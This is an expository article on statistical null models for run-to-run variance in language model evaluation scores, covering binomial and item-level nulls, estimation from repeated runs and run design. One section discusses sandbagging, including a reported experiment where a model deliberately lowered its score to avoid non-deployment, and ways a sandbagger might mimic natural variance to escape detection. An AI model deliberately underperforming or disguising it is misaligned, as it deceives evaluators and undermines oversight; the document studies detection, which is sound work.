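# Null models of run-to-run variance in language model evaluation scores

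## Run-to-run variance and the purpose of a null model

Developers and auditors use tests to measure what a language model can do and how safely it behaves. A test consists of a list of items (questions, prompts or tasks) and a rule for scoring each response. A run is one pass through all the items, and its score is usually the average over them. When they repeat a test on the same model, the score tends to change a little. Run-to-run variance, or rerun variance, measures these changes. To judge whether the size of these changes is unusual, an evaluator needs a null model, a statistical description of the scores to expect if nothing of interest is going on.

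Scores often vary little between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes three runs of each model on each test. Only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for the model's random choices, changed between runs. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. Scores varied most on AA-LCR-Ar, which has only 100 questions. The standard deviation across the three runs there was 3.1 points on average and 4.2 at most. Scores tend to vary more on small tests, since one changed answer out of 100 moves the score by a full point.

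Suppose three runs score 70, 72 and 74, so their mean is 72. The variance is the typical squared distance from the mean. We calculate it by adding the squared distances (4, 0 and 4) and dividing by one less than the number of runs, which gives 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 2, and is in points, like the scores. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as an average. It describes how far the estimate would typically move if someone repeated the whole exercise. For the average of these three runs, it is 2 divided by the square root of 3, or about 1.2 points. Much confusion about error bars comes from not specifying what repeating the exercise means, particularly whether the repeat uses the same questions or new ones.

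### What can change between one run and the next

A multiple-choice chemistry question stays the same when it is rerun. But in tests where the model works in a software environment, the environment is part of the item and can behave differently on different days. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists this environmental randomness, along with sampling, hardware and the evaluation procedure, among the reasons not to treat a language model as a deterministic function.

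A prompt template adds instructions to the question, fixes the order and lettering of the options, and specifies the form of the answer. A team normally keeps its template constant across runs, but another team running nominally the same test may use a different one.

The model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, a different early token can change the reasoning that follows, so the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, as *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) notes for coding problems. A model's pass probability for an item is the chance that the model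 passes that item on a new run.

Fixing the seed should make the draws repeat, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls both this and lowering the temperature brittle because they work only on the exact same model. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Computers round the results of additions, so changing the order of the terms in a long sum can slightly change the total. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that order depends on how many requests a server processes together, which depends on how much other people are using it. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

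A grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, turns the response into a score. A language model grader adds its own sampling noise unless it decodes greedily, as the judges in *Jais 3* do. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found in one safety example that the choice of judge model contributed more to the uncertainty of the average score than any other source did. Three runs with one fixed judge would not show that uncertainty. Averaging the item scores adds no randomness, but the rules for handling items can change the result, for instance whether an unreadable answer counts as a failure or is excluded.

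A figure for run-to-run variance therefore means little without a list of what the evaluator held constant. The word "seed" has two meanings. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses "seed noise" for the spread in scores between models trained separately from different random starting points. Rerun variance concerns a single finished model, where the seed is used to generate its answers.

### Reruns and the choice of questions

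A model's score depends partly on which questions happened to be written for the test. This source of uncertainty is called question-sampling error, and rerunning the model on the same questions neither reveals nor reduces it. Wang illustrates this with 100 true/false questions and two deterministic models. Model A answers 50 correctly and model B answers 52. Neither score changes between runs, so the rerun variance is zero, but B's lead is not reliable evidence that B is better. On another 100 questions of the same kind, A might have answered 46 correctly, or 55. If A can correctly answer half of all such questions, its score will vary from one set of 100 to another with a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two is not unusual.

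Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes this division for language model tests. The score on a question is the average the model would reach if asked that question endlessly, plus a random part that differs each time. The variance of the test score is the sum of the variance from differences between these averages and the variance from the random part. In Miller's worked example, the pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the random part accounts for two thirds of the total variance. Asking each question many times could remove those two thirds but not the remaining third.

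On real tests, repeated runs can help much less. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* analyses five runs of 16 models on 99 programming problems. For the median model, unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval (the range of values for the true score that the data leave plausible) by only 14%. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between problems. Wang, with far more data, reports that noise from the answers typically exceeds noise from the questions. The two findings are compatible because Wang's concerns the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the question noise cancels in a comparison but remains in a single model's score.

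The uncertainty that matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the US standards institute's work on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that a model is bad at chemistry requires an estimate of the uncertainty in generalized accuracy, but checking whether five runs of one test agree suspiciously well requires only the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy.

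Lowering the temperature can move variance from one of the two terms to the other without reducing the total. Miller considers a true/false test whose pass probabilities are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under greedy decoding, the model always passes questions whose pass probability was above one half and always fails those below it. The random variance within each question falls to zero, but the variance between questions triples. These changes offset each other exactly, so the total uncertainty of a single run is unchanged. An evaluator who looked only at reruns would see identical scores and might wrongly conclude that the estimate is precise.

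### Two uses of a null model

A fair coin is the simplest null model. In 100 tosses it gives 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If someone reported 70 heads, which is four standard deviations above the average, we would naturally conclude that the coin is biased. Now suppose someone reports three series of 100 tosses with exactly 50 heads in each. Each series is unremarkable on its own, since a fair coin gives exactly 50 heads about 8% of the time, but three in a row should happen only about once in 2,000 attempts. The results vary much less than the null model predicts, even though their average matches it.

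Nearly all work on language model evaluation uses null models to test whether a difference in scores is larger than noise. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, gives the standard example, a null hypothesis that two models are tied. The evaluator estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce between tied models, and takes an observed gap seriously only if it is clearly larger.

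Researchers who don't measure run-to-run variance can mistake it for a difference between training recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) ranked recipes by their scores before repeating one recipe with only the training seed changed. The spread of those repeats, which the paper describes as the results of "doing nothing at all", was roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 percentage points that a 1,000-item test implies. Some of the differences reported before then were too small for the measurements to resolve.

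The second use is to test whether results are steadier than noise allows. Statisticians call variation below what the null model predicts underdispersion, and a test for it uses the lower tail, where the spread is too small, instead of the upper. The method is much the same, but the choice of comparison needs more care. An ordinary standard error, computed from the scatter of scores across items, includes question-sampling error, which is absent from reruns on the same items. The deterministic model with its 50 correct answers would look impossibly consistent against that standard error, because the formula gives a standard deviation of 5 points and the reruns give zero. NIST's summary similarly describes intervals of this kind as under-confident, meaning too wide, for accuracy on a fixed set of questions. A null model for reruns has to start from each item's pass probability, because a model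 that scores 50% by knowing half the answers for certain varies far less than one that has an even chance on every question.

Results can also fall below the null model's prediction when nobody has an apparent motive to produce them. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds and counted how many pairs differed significantly. The count was higher than the null hypothesis predicts on one test, nq, and lower on another, hellaswag. A shortfall like the one on hellaswag calls for a technical explanation first.

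### Why too little noise might matter

The second question arises from a worry about sandbagging, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as "the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations". In safety testing, the term also covers behaviour that a model deliberately changes because it is being evaluated, such as refusing requests it would otherwise grant. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI systems, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that warning and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, the result is evidence that a model can deliberately lower its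 score, but weak evidence that models do so unprompted.

A model that deliberately controls its score might show too little run-to-run variance. For example, a model might be able to pass nearly every item on a 100-item test but aim for about 50%. If it fails the same items every time, or somehow keeps count, its scores will vary less than those of a model with a real even chance on each item, which would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Investigators have caught fabricated scientific data by a similar lack of noise. This inference is unreliable, though, because if the model chooses at random on each item whether to fail, its scores will vary by the full 5 points, which is more than if it were doing its best. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) grants that a sophisticated enough sandbagger could imitate both the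 accuracy and the response distribution of a weaker model, and there seems to be no reason why its run-to-run variance should be harder to imitate. The hypothesis that concealment lowers variance needs testing on models whose concealment is known.

Earlier work has looked for concealment in the scores themselves. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test on a sequence of scores to tell sandbagging from incompetence, partly for evaluators who have no access to a model's internals. Clinical neuropsychologists have long used forced-choice tests on patients who may be feigning an impairment. Someone who does not know the answers scores at chance, so a score well below chance implies that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform, but did not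 find this avoidance. The models drifted towards particular answer positions instead.

Any such test also needs a comparison set, meaning the models or conditions whose variation the result is compared against. Ideally these are honest models, which don't try to mislead the evaluator, but an evaluator can only assume that honesty, not certify it. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is a shortfall relative to what the model can really do, which may be unknown. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave their auditors a weaker reference model that the auditors knew to be benign, which nobody can know about a model outside an experiment. Even so, the auditors in the first phase flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two actual sandbaggers.

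In practice, a model counts as "honest" if nobody knows of any concealment. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a cohort it treats as genuine to calibrate a test of whether a model's pattern of passes and failures is plausible, with the cutoff at a 10% false-positive rate. A comparison set for rerun variance similarly assumes that its members are genuine. If some of them were holding their scores steady, the estimate of normal variance would be too low, and a suspect model with equally little noise would pass as normal.

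## Calculating the variance that independent answers produce

The simplest null model for reruns uses only the average score and the number of items. It assumes that the language model has the same chance of passing every item, so it predicts too much variation for almost any real test. Giving each item its own pass probability removes that error but requires data from repeated runs.

### The binomial null and the item-level null

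Suppose each of N items scores 0 or 1, and the model has the same chance p of passing each one. The variance of one item's score is then p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and it is zero when the outcome is certain. If the answers to different items are independent, their variances add up, so the number of passes has variance Np(1 − p). The test score is that number divided by N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N². The score therefore has variance

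p(1 − p) / N

For 200 items and an average score of 90%, the binomial null gives a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200, or 0.00045, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points.

In a real test, a model knows some answers for certain, has no idea about others and wavers on a few. Write pᵢ for its pass probability on item i. The variances still add up, but each item now contributes its own amount, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the variance of the score becomes

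Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

where Σ means the sum over all items. This is the item-level null. Items that the model always passes or always fails add nothing to it.

A few lines of algebra connect the two. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the items equals the average of pᵢ minus the average of pᵢ². The average of pᵢ is the mean score p. The average of the squares is p² + V, where V is the variance of the pass probabilities across items, meaning their average squared distance from p. Subtracting one from the other leaves p − p² − V, so

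rerun variance = [p(1 − p) − V] / N

Because V cannot be negative, the item-level null never predicts more variation than the binomial null. The two agree only if every item is equally hard for the model. If some items are easier than others and the model's answers are independent, its scores will look underdispersed relative to the binomial null.

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 items, always passing 170, always failing 10 and passing each of the other 20 half the time. Its mean score is (170 + 10)/200, or 90%. Only those 20 items vary, and each adds 0.25 to the variance of the number passed, for a total of 5. Dividing by 200² gives a score variance of 0.000125, or a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The identity gives the same variance, since V is 0.065 and (0.09 − 0.065)/200 = 0.000125. The binomial null, which uses only the mean score, predicts a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

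| Pass probabilities on 200 items, mean 90% | Rerun variance as a share of the binomial | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every item | 100% | 2.1 points |
| 170 always pass, 10 always fail, 20 pass half the time | 28% | 1.1 points |
| 180 always pass, 20 always fail | 0% | 0 points |

An auditor who used the wrong null could wrongly conclude that this model was concealing something. Suppose 20 runs have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the true value. Under the binomial null, a spread that small has a probability of about one in a thousand. Exact ties are also common. The score is always 170 passes plus the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, so two runs match exactly about one time in eight, and every run scores between 85% and 95%.

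Some graders give partial credit, for instance a harmfulness rating between 0 and 1. For such scores, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) overstates the variance and should be replaced by the variance of the item's scores over repeated runs. Miller found that the Llama 3 technical report applied the binomial formula to fractional scores and so tended to overstate their standard errors.

### Standard errors that include the choice of questions

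Most published error bars come from a more general formula. Miller recommends dividing the sample variance of the item scores by the number of items and taking the square root to get the standard error. A 95% confidence interval then extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. With a single run of 0/1 scores, the standard error equals the standard deviation of the binomial null, the square root of p(1 − p)/N, apart from a negligible correction. It includes V because it also has to cover question-sampling error.

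Questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. If a model finds a passage easy, it tends to do well on all of them, and ten such questions tell an evaluator less than ten unrelated ones. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. It starts from the squared ordinary standard error and adds the following sum over all pairs of different items i and j in the same group, counting each pair in both orders:

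(1/N²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the mean score. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 for an Anthropic model, about three times the ordinary figure. It grew by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages, and by a factor of only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

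*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing many sets of questions from GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. When each set of 100 problems came from 100 templates, the scores of a small mathematics model had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Clustering corrections calculated from the test itself were also unreliable when there were few groups. With ten templates, 95% intervals calculated by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the figure fell to 53% when all the tasks came from two code repositories.

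This widening does not belong in a null model for reruns. An easy passage raises the pass probabilities of its questions, but those probabilities stay the same from run to run. Grouped questions increase rerun variance only if the random parts of their answers are positively correlated, which can happen when the answers share something generated afresh in each run. An auditor who judged reruns of DROP by its clustered standard error would be using a value three times the binomial standard error, which is itself too large.

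### How far below the binomial a typical model falls

Miller splits the variance into two parts, which Wang calls data variance (from the questions) and prediction variance (from the answers). For 0/1 scores, the total variance on a random question is p(1 − p), the data variance is V, and the prediction variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Rearranging this split and dividing by N gives the identity above. Differences between reruns reflect only the prediction variance.

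To guess the rerun variance from a single published score, an evaluator needs to know how pass probabilities typically spread. Wang found that a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p fits them well. Beta distributions are a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b), and a small a + b piles the probability up at the two ends, which here means many items that are nearly certain passes or nearly certain failures. The variance is

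mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 1)

With a = p and b = 1 − p, the mean is p and a + b is 1, so V equals p(1 − p)/2. Substituting this into the identity gives

rerun variance = p(1 − p) / (2N)

Typical rerun variance is thus half the binomial variance, and the standard deviation is about 71% of the binomial figure. For 200 items at 90%, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the binomial and 1.1 in the worked example. For other Beta distributions, typical rerun variance is (a + b)/(a + b + 1) times the binomial variance. In Miller's example, pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a = b = 1 and the ratio is two thirds, as Miller calculated.

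Wang's Beta curves follow the observed distributions closely, and they also predict the noise in comparisons between pairs of models on many tests. But Wang produced the observed distributions by pooling the answers of models with similar accuracy. If one model always passes an item and another always fails it, the pooled pass rate is 50%, even though neither model's result changes between runs. A single model's probabilities are therefore probably more extreme than the pooled ones, and its rerun variance is probably lower than the factor of one half implies.

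Wang found that the distributions become more two-peaked as accuracy rises, which lowers the share further for strong models. The distributions for very weak models usually have a single peak. A model that guesses blindly among four options has a 25% chance of being correct on every item, so V is zero and the binomial null is exact. Wang notes that the Beta prediction fails near chance level on tests such as MMLU, where a model can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so it remains open whether refusals or other safety behaviours follow the same curve.

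In programming tests run at low temperature, the variance between reruns is well below half the binomial variance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* used temperature 0.3 where the provider allowed it and found that differences between problems accounted for 74% of the total variance in the median model, which leaves reruns with about a quarter of the binomial variance. Across the 14 models in the main analysis, the reruns' share ranged from 41% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5% for Qwen-Turbo. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% on the 99 problems, for which the binomial null predicts a standard deviation of 4.9 points, but its item-level figures give 2.3. For Qwen-Turbo, the two values are 4.8 and 1.1. Rerun variance was low because, on average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Half the binomial variance is a reasonable first guess for a correctness test at ordinary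 sampling temperatures, but an accusation should rest on an estimate from the model and test in question.

### Estimating the item-level null from repeated runs

An evaluator with K runs can estimate each pass probability by the share of runs in which the model passed the item, written p̂ᵢ. The obvious next step is to put p̂ᵢ into pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), but this underestimates the variance. Consider two runs of an item that the model passes half the time. A quarter of the time it passes both, a quarter of the time it fails both, and otherwise p̂ᵢ is one half. The estimate p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) is zero in the first two cases and 0.25 in the third, so it averages 0.125, exactly half the true value of 0.25. In general, the estimate is too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K, and multiplying by K/(K − 1) corrects it. The estimated rerun variance is then

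[K / (K − 1)] × Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) / N²

Without the correction, five runs give a variance estimate that is 20% too low on average. Adding items doesn't help, because every item has the same proportional bias. Suspiciously steady scores are then harder to detect, because their variance is compared with a null variance that is itself too low.

The estimate of V also needs a correction, because the variance of the p̂ᵢ across items includes chance variation from the small number of runs. The correction subtracts the corrected average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) divided by K. In Wang's comparison of two models on MATH500, a mathematics test, the uncorrected estimate of the data variance with five answers per question had a relative error of around 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

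The variance can also be calculated directly from the K total scores. This estimate is also right on average, but it is far less precise. Wang simulated five runs of 100 items, each with a pass probability of one half, and found that the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the items. The estimate from the totals typically misses the true rerun variance by about 70%, compared with about 3% for the estimate from the items. The item estimate is more precise because it combines 100 separate small measurements of the same randomness, while the other uses only five numbers.

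The advantage is smaller when few items vary, but still large. In the 200-item example with five runs, the item-level estimate is typically off by about 7%. Matching that accuracy with total scores alone would take around 400 runs. Evaluators who want others to be able to check a claim about rerun variance should therefore publish the outcome of every item in every run, since total scores omit most of the information.

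Two or three runs are often enough for a first estimate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* used two runs on half the problems to estimate the share of variance due to differences between problems, then compared that estimate with the share in the other half. The estimates missed by about 0.10 on average. With all five runs on both halves, they still missed by 0.08 because the two halves contained different problems. Pass probabilities estimated on some items are therefore a poor guide to others, so the null should be calculated from the same items as the suspect scores.

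The usual mistake at this stage is to pool the runs, treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent questions. One paper's pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as they should have been for a claim about the 99 it tested. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the extreme case of two models that answer deterministically, with one slightly ahead. Each rerun repeats the same outcomes and adds no evidence, but a test that counts reruns as new data would, after enough of them, find the difference significant at any chosen level. Repeated verdicts from a language model grader have the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared binomial intervals for a grader's rate of wrongly accepting answers with the rate calculated from human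 labels. The intervals missed the human-labeled rate in all 42 settings.

The predicted variance also depends on whose runs supply the pass probabilities. If a suspect model deliberately fails the same 50 items every time, its own runs will give those items pass probabilities of zero, and the item-level null will predict no variation from them. The model's consistency on these items can look unusual only if the pass probabilities come from a comparison set.

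### When to resample and when to use a hierarchical model

A bootstrap measures a statistic's uncertainty by recalculating it many times on data redrawn from the sample. Redrawing items at random with replacement imitates writing a new test, so it measures question-sampling error. To simulate a rerun, the evaluator keeps the items fixed and draws a new pass or fail for each one, with probability p̂ᵢ of a pass. The evaluator then measures the spread of the simulated scores.

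Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The formula is enough for the variance of an average score. Simulation is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the flip rate or the gap between the highest and lowest of five scores. It also gives the whole distribution of scores, including the chance of an exact tie.

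This kind of simulation has the same bias as the uncorrected formula. A model with a 90% chance of passing an item will pass it in all five runs 59% of the time, and the simulation will then treat the item as a certain pass. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* tested both methods on artificial data with known pass probabilities. Nominal 95% intervals for the average score on a fixed set of problems contained the true value in 91.3% to 94.5% of cases with the corrected formula, but in only 86.3% to 90.5% with simulated runs.

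A hierarchical model can reduce this problem. It assumes that the pass probabilities come from a common distribution, for instance a Beta, and estimates a and b from all the items together. The estimate for an item passed k times out of K becomes

(a + k) / (a + b + K)

which pulls extreme results slightly towards the middle. With the values that *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* fitted for GPT-4.1 (0.17 and 0.11), a problem passed five times out of five gets a pass probability of 98% instead of 100%. This approach makes sense with few runs per item, with items in natural groups, or with several models in the comparison set, since each item can then borrow information from the rest. The same paper warns that the fit is sensitive when a and b are far below 1, as they were for all of its models.

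A poorly chosen prior distribution can introduce a larger error than the bias it is meant to correct. Analysts often start from a flat prior, which treats all pass probabilities as equally plausible before seeing the data. Applied separately to each item, it gives an item passed five times out of five a pass probability of only 86%. In the 200-item example, the 180 items that never change would then be treated as varying a little, and the predicted standard deviation would be about 2.4 points. This is higher than the binomial figure and more than twice the true one, so an honest model's scores would look suspiciously stable.

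For graders with more than two possible verdicts, *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) gives simple formulas for estimates based on the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to several categories. The same care about the prior applies if an evaluator uses these estimates item by item.

### Normal approximations in small tests

Confidence intervals are usually calculated from standard errors using the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models of known accuracy, then counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. At 100 questions, the standard 95% interval did so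 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Both types of interval were less reliable on smaller tests.

The standard interval fails most obviously at the extremes. If a model passes all 20 items of a test, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy under which the observed score would not be surprising, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a flat prior on the overall accuracy. Both put the lower limit for 20 passes out of 20 at about 84%. The flat prior does little harm here because it is applied once to the whole test, rather than 200 times as in the problem described above.

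For questions in groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. They recommend a hierarchical model in which each group has its own pass rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall accuracy. Their dispute with Miller is narrower than their paper's title suggests. Miller relies on the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works with thousands. They decline to say how many questions are enough, but the alternatives are so easy to calculate that there is little reason to look for a threshold.

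For reruns, the relevant count is the number of items whose results can change, which is only 20 in the 200-item test. If a model always refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and has an even chance of refusing each of the other five, its score can take only six values, and two runs will have the same score about a quarter of the time. A bell curve describes this distribution badly, but simulating it or calculating the six probabilities directly takes seconds. The Wilson interval doesn't solve this problem. It describes uncertainty about a single underlying accuracy and assumes every item has the same chance of success, so it is too wide for the same reason as the binomial null.

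### When the answers are not independent

Both null models add the variances of the items, which is correct only if random variation in one item's result is unrelated to random variation in another's. Otherwise, the rerun variance has an extra term, the sum of the covariances between all pairs of items, divided by N². A covariance is positive when two items tend to pass on the same runs, and negative when one tends to pass on runs where the other fails.

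Positive covariances arise when several items depend on something the model generates once per run. For example, a grader might check ten requirements against a single attempt at a programming task, so one early mistake could cause several checks to fail. If m items share a context and the random parts of their scores have correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten items and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large and the standard deviation more than doubles. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Qiu tests the same formula for questions from a shared source, where it describes variance from the choice of questions rather than variance between runs.

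A prompt template drawn once per run affects every item in that run. Suppose in the 200-item example half the templates raise the expected score by two points and the other half lower it by two. This adds 4 to the variance of 1.25 (in squared points), and the standard deviation rises from 1.1 to 2.3 points. A longer test would not shrink the added part, because all its items would still share the template. If the evaluator instead draws a fresh template for each item in each run, the effect becomes part of the item's pass probability and the null model holds. Wang makes the same point about training seeds: the item-level formula covers seeds that act separately on each answer, but not a training seed, which changes all the answers together.

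If items are independent, the variance of the total scores across runs should match the sum of the items' individual variances, apart from chance. A larger variance in the totals points to a shared influence on the items, and a smaller one points to items that offset each other. With five runs, the variance estimated from the totals is so imprecise that only a large discrepancy would be detectable.

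Runs also have to be independent of each other. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, average pass rates differed by at most 1.4 points between the five run numbers, and pairs of runs with neighbouring numbers agreed no more often than other pairs did. These checks could not detect a provider that stored one response and returned it every time, which would look like a model with almost no randomness. The paper recommends that future studies record the time of each request or interleave the runs.

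Some researchers report overdispersion instead. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Buran and Čadek start from a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the model's ability and the item's difficulty, and add a parameter for extra variation. This markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, applied the same approach and also found overdispersion, with repeated attempts more alike than binomial sampling predicts.

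These findings can be consistent with the identity, even though they seem to contradict it, because they may describe variation across items rather than across runs. In a table with a row for each item and a column for each run, a model that nearly always passes some items and nearly always fails others will have row totals close to zero or to the number of runs. Those totals are much more spread out than a binomial with a common pass rate would predict, while the column totals, which are the run scores, are less spread out than it predicts. A Rasch model allows for differences in item difficulty, but an item may still be easier or harder for a particular language model than that model's general ability suggests, which would also make the extra parameter useful. Only a real difference between runs, such as a tool that fails throughout one of them, raises the rerun variance above the item-level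 null. An evaluator who reads that scores are "overdispersed" should check whether the term refers to the row totals or the column totals.

Negative covariances are the ones that would matter for concealment, for instance if a model kept a running count of its failures so that it could hit a target score. They can be tiny and still have a large effect. Among 200 equally uncertain items, a correlation of about −0.005 between every pair is enough to remove all variation from the total score. Comparing two items, even over many hundreds of runs, would not reveal a correlation that small.

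## Measuring sampling, seed and hardware noise with repeated runs

To measure rerun variance, an evaluator has to run the same test several times and know what differed between the runs. In the simplest design, only the random seed differs. Measuring the effect of hardware or software requires comparing runs on different setups, because changing either can shift every run's score in the same direction, which repeated runs on a single setup cannot reveal.

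### Setting up the runs

The evaluator first fixes the model snapshot, meaning one exact version of the weights, because the provider may later attach the same product name to a newer model. The evaluator also keeps the provider, prompts, sampling settings, grader and response length limit the same. The length limit is easy to forget. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) tested a small language model on 83 problems from AMC 2023, a mathematics competition. Its score fell from 66.0% to 57.3% when they lowered the limit from 4,608 tokens to 3,072, whereas changing only the seed gave a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

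The seed must change from run to run. Test programs often fix it so that others can reproduce the result, and rerunning one unchanged may return the same answers. Gkountouras and colleagues normally use one fixed seed, but repeated some evaluations with two others to measure sampling noise.

How much else an evaluator can control depends on where the model runs. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) recommends recording different information in each of three situations. It focuses mainly on the inference engine, the software that loads a trained model and generates its responses.

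| Where the model runs | What to record |
|---|---|
| On the evaluator's own machines | Engine and version, exact model file and numerical precision, hardware, decoding settings, handling of the prompt template, optimisation settings |
| At a commercial provider | Provider, exact model identifier, date, all request settings, any version code that comes back with the response |
| Through a router that forwards requests to several providers | Router and version, routing policy, provider and model behind each request, whether retries and fallbacks were on |

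Providers can change hidden components at any time, so Pape and colleagues advise evaluators to repeat important tests and treat the results as tied to a date. To keep such changes out of a measurement of sampling noise, an evaluator can interleave the runs, sending each item once for every run before moving on to the next. A change halfway through the test then affects all the runs about equally. If each run takes place on a different day, the measured spread also includes the effects of any changes the provider made between runs.

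For every item in every run, the log should record the item's identifier, the seed, the prompt as the model received it, the full response and its length, the extracted answer, the grader's verdict, the time, and any error or retry. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, label each item with a short code computed from its content, so items can be matched across runs even if their order changes. They mark answers as wrong if their program cannot read them, and on one mathematics test up to 17.4% of answers were unreadable. Excluding those answers would give a different score and a different rerun variance, so the log needs to distinguish wrong answers from unreadable ones.

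### How many runs to make

Published standard deviations often come from three runs, which is too few to estimate the spread precisely. If run scores are normally distributed and three runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.5 to 6.3 points. For the same observed standard deviation, the interval is 0.6 to 2.9 points with five runs, 0.7 to 1.8 with ten, and 0.8 to 1.5 with twenty.

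These intervals apply to standard deviations calculated from total scores. When each item's result is logged, five runs are usually enough to predict how much the totals should vary if the answers are independent. Checking that the totals do vary by that amount takes more runs, and ten is a sensible minimum.

Some evaluations already contain many runs but don't report them separately. Gkountouras and colleagues draw 32 answers to each problem and report the average. If the draws are independent, the first answers to all the problems make up one run, the second answers make up another, and so on for 32 runs. An evaluator can recover these runs only if the test program logs each answer separately.

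With so few runs, the choice of standard deviation formula also matters. By default, the numerical library NumPy divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by the number of runs, rather than by one less. With three runs, this makes the standard deviation 18% smaller than the usual formula does. Gkountouras and colleagues trained three models with the same recipe and report a standard deviation of 1.0 for scores of 86.8, 84.3 and 85.5, where the usual formula gives about 1.2. An error of this size hardly matters in most papers, but it matters when testing for missing noise, because it makes results look steadier than they were.

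### Spreads on capability tests

In *Jais 3*, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points on AA-LCR-Ar (100 questions), 1.3 on AraDiCE-Culture (180 questions) and just under 0.2 on ArabicMMLU (about 14,000 questions). Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a test 140 times as long should have about a twelfth of the spread. The rest of the difference between AA-LCR-Ar and ArabicMMLU comes mostly from the higher scores on ArabicMMLU, since scores vary less between runs when a model answers most questions correctly.

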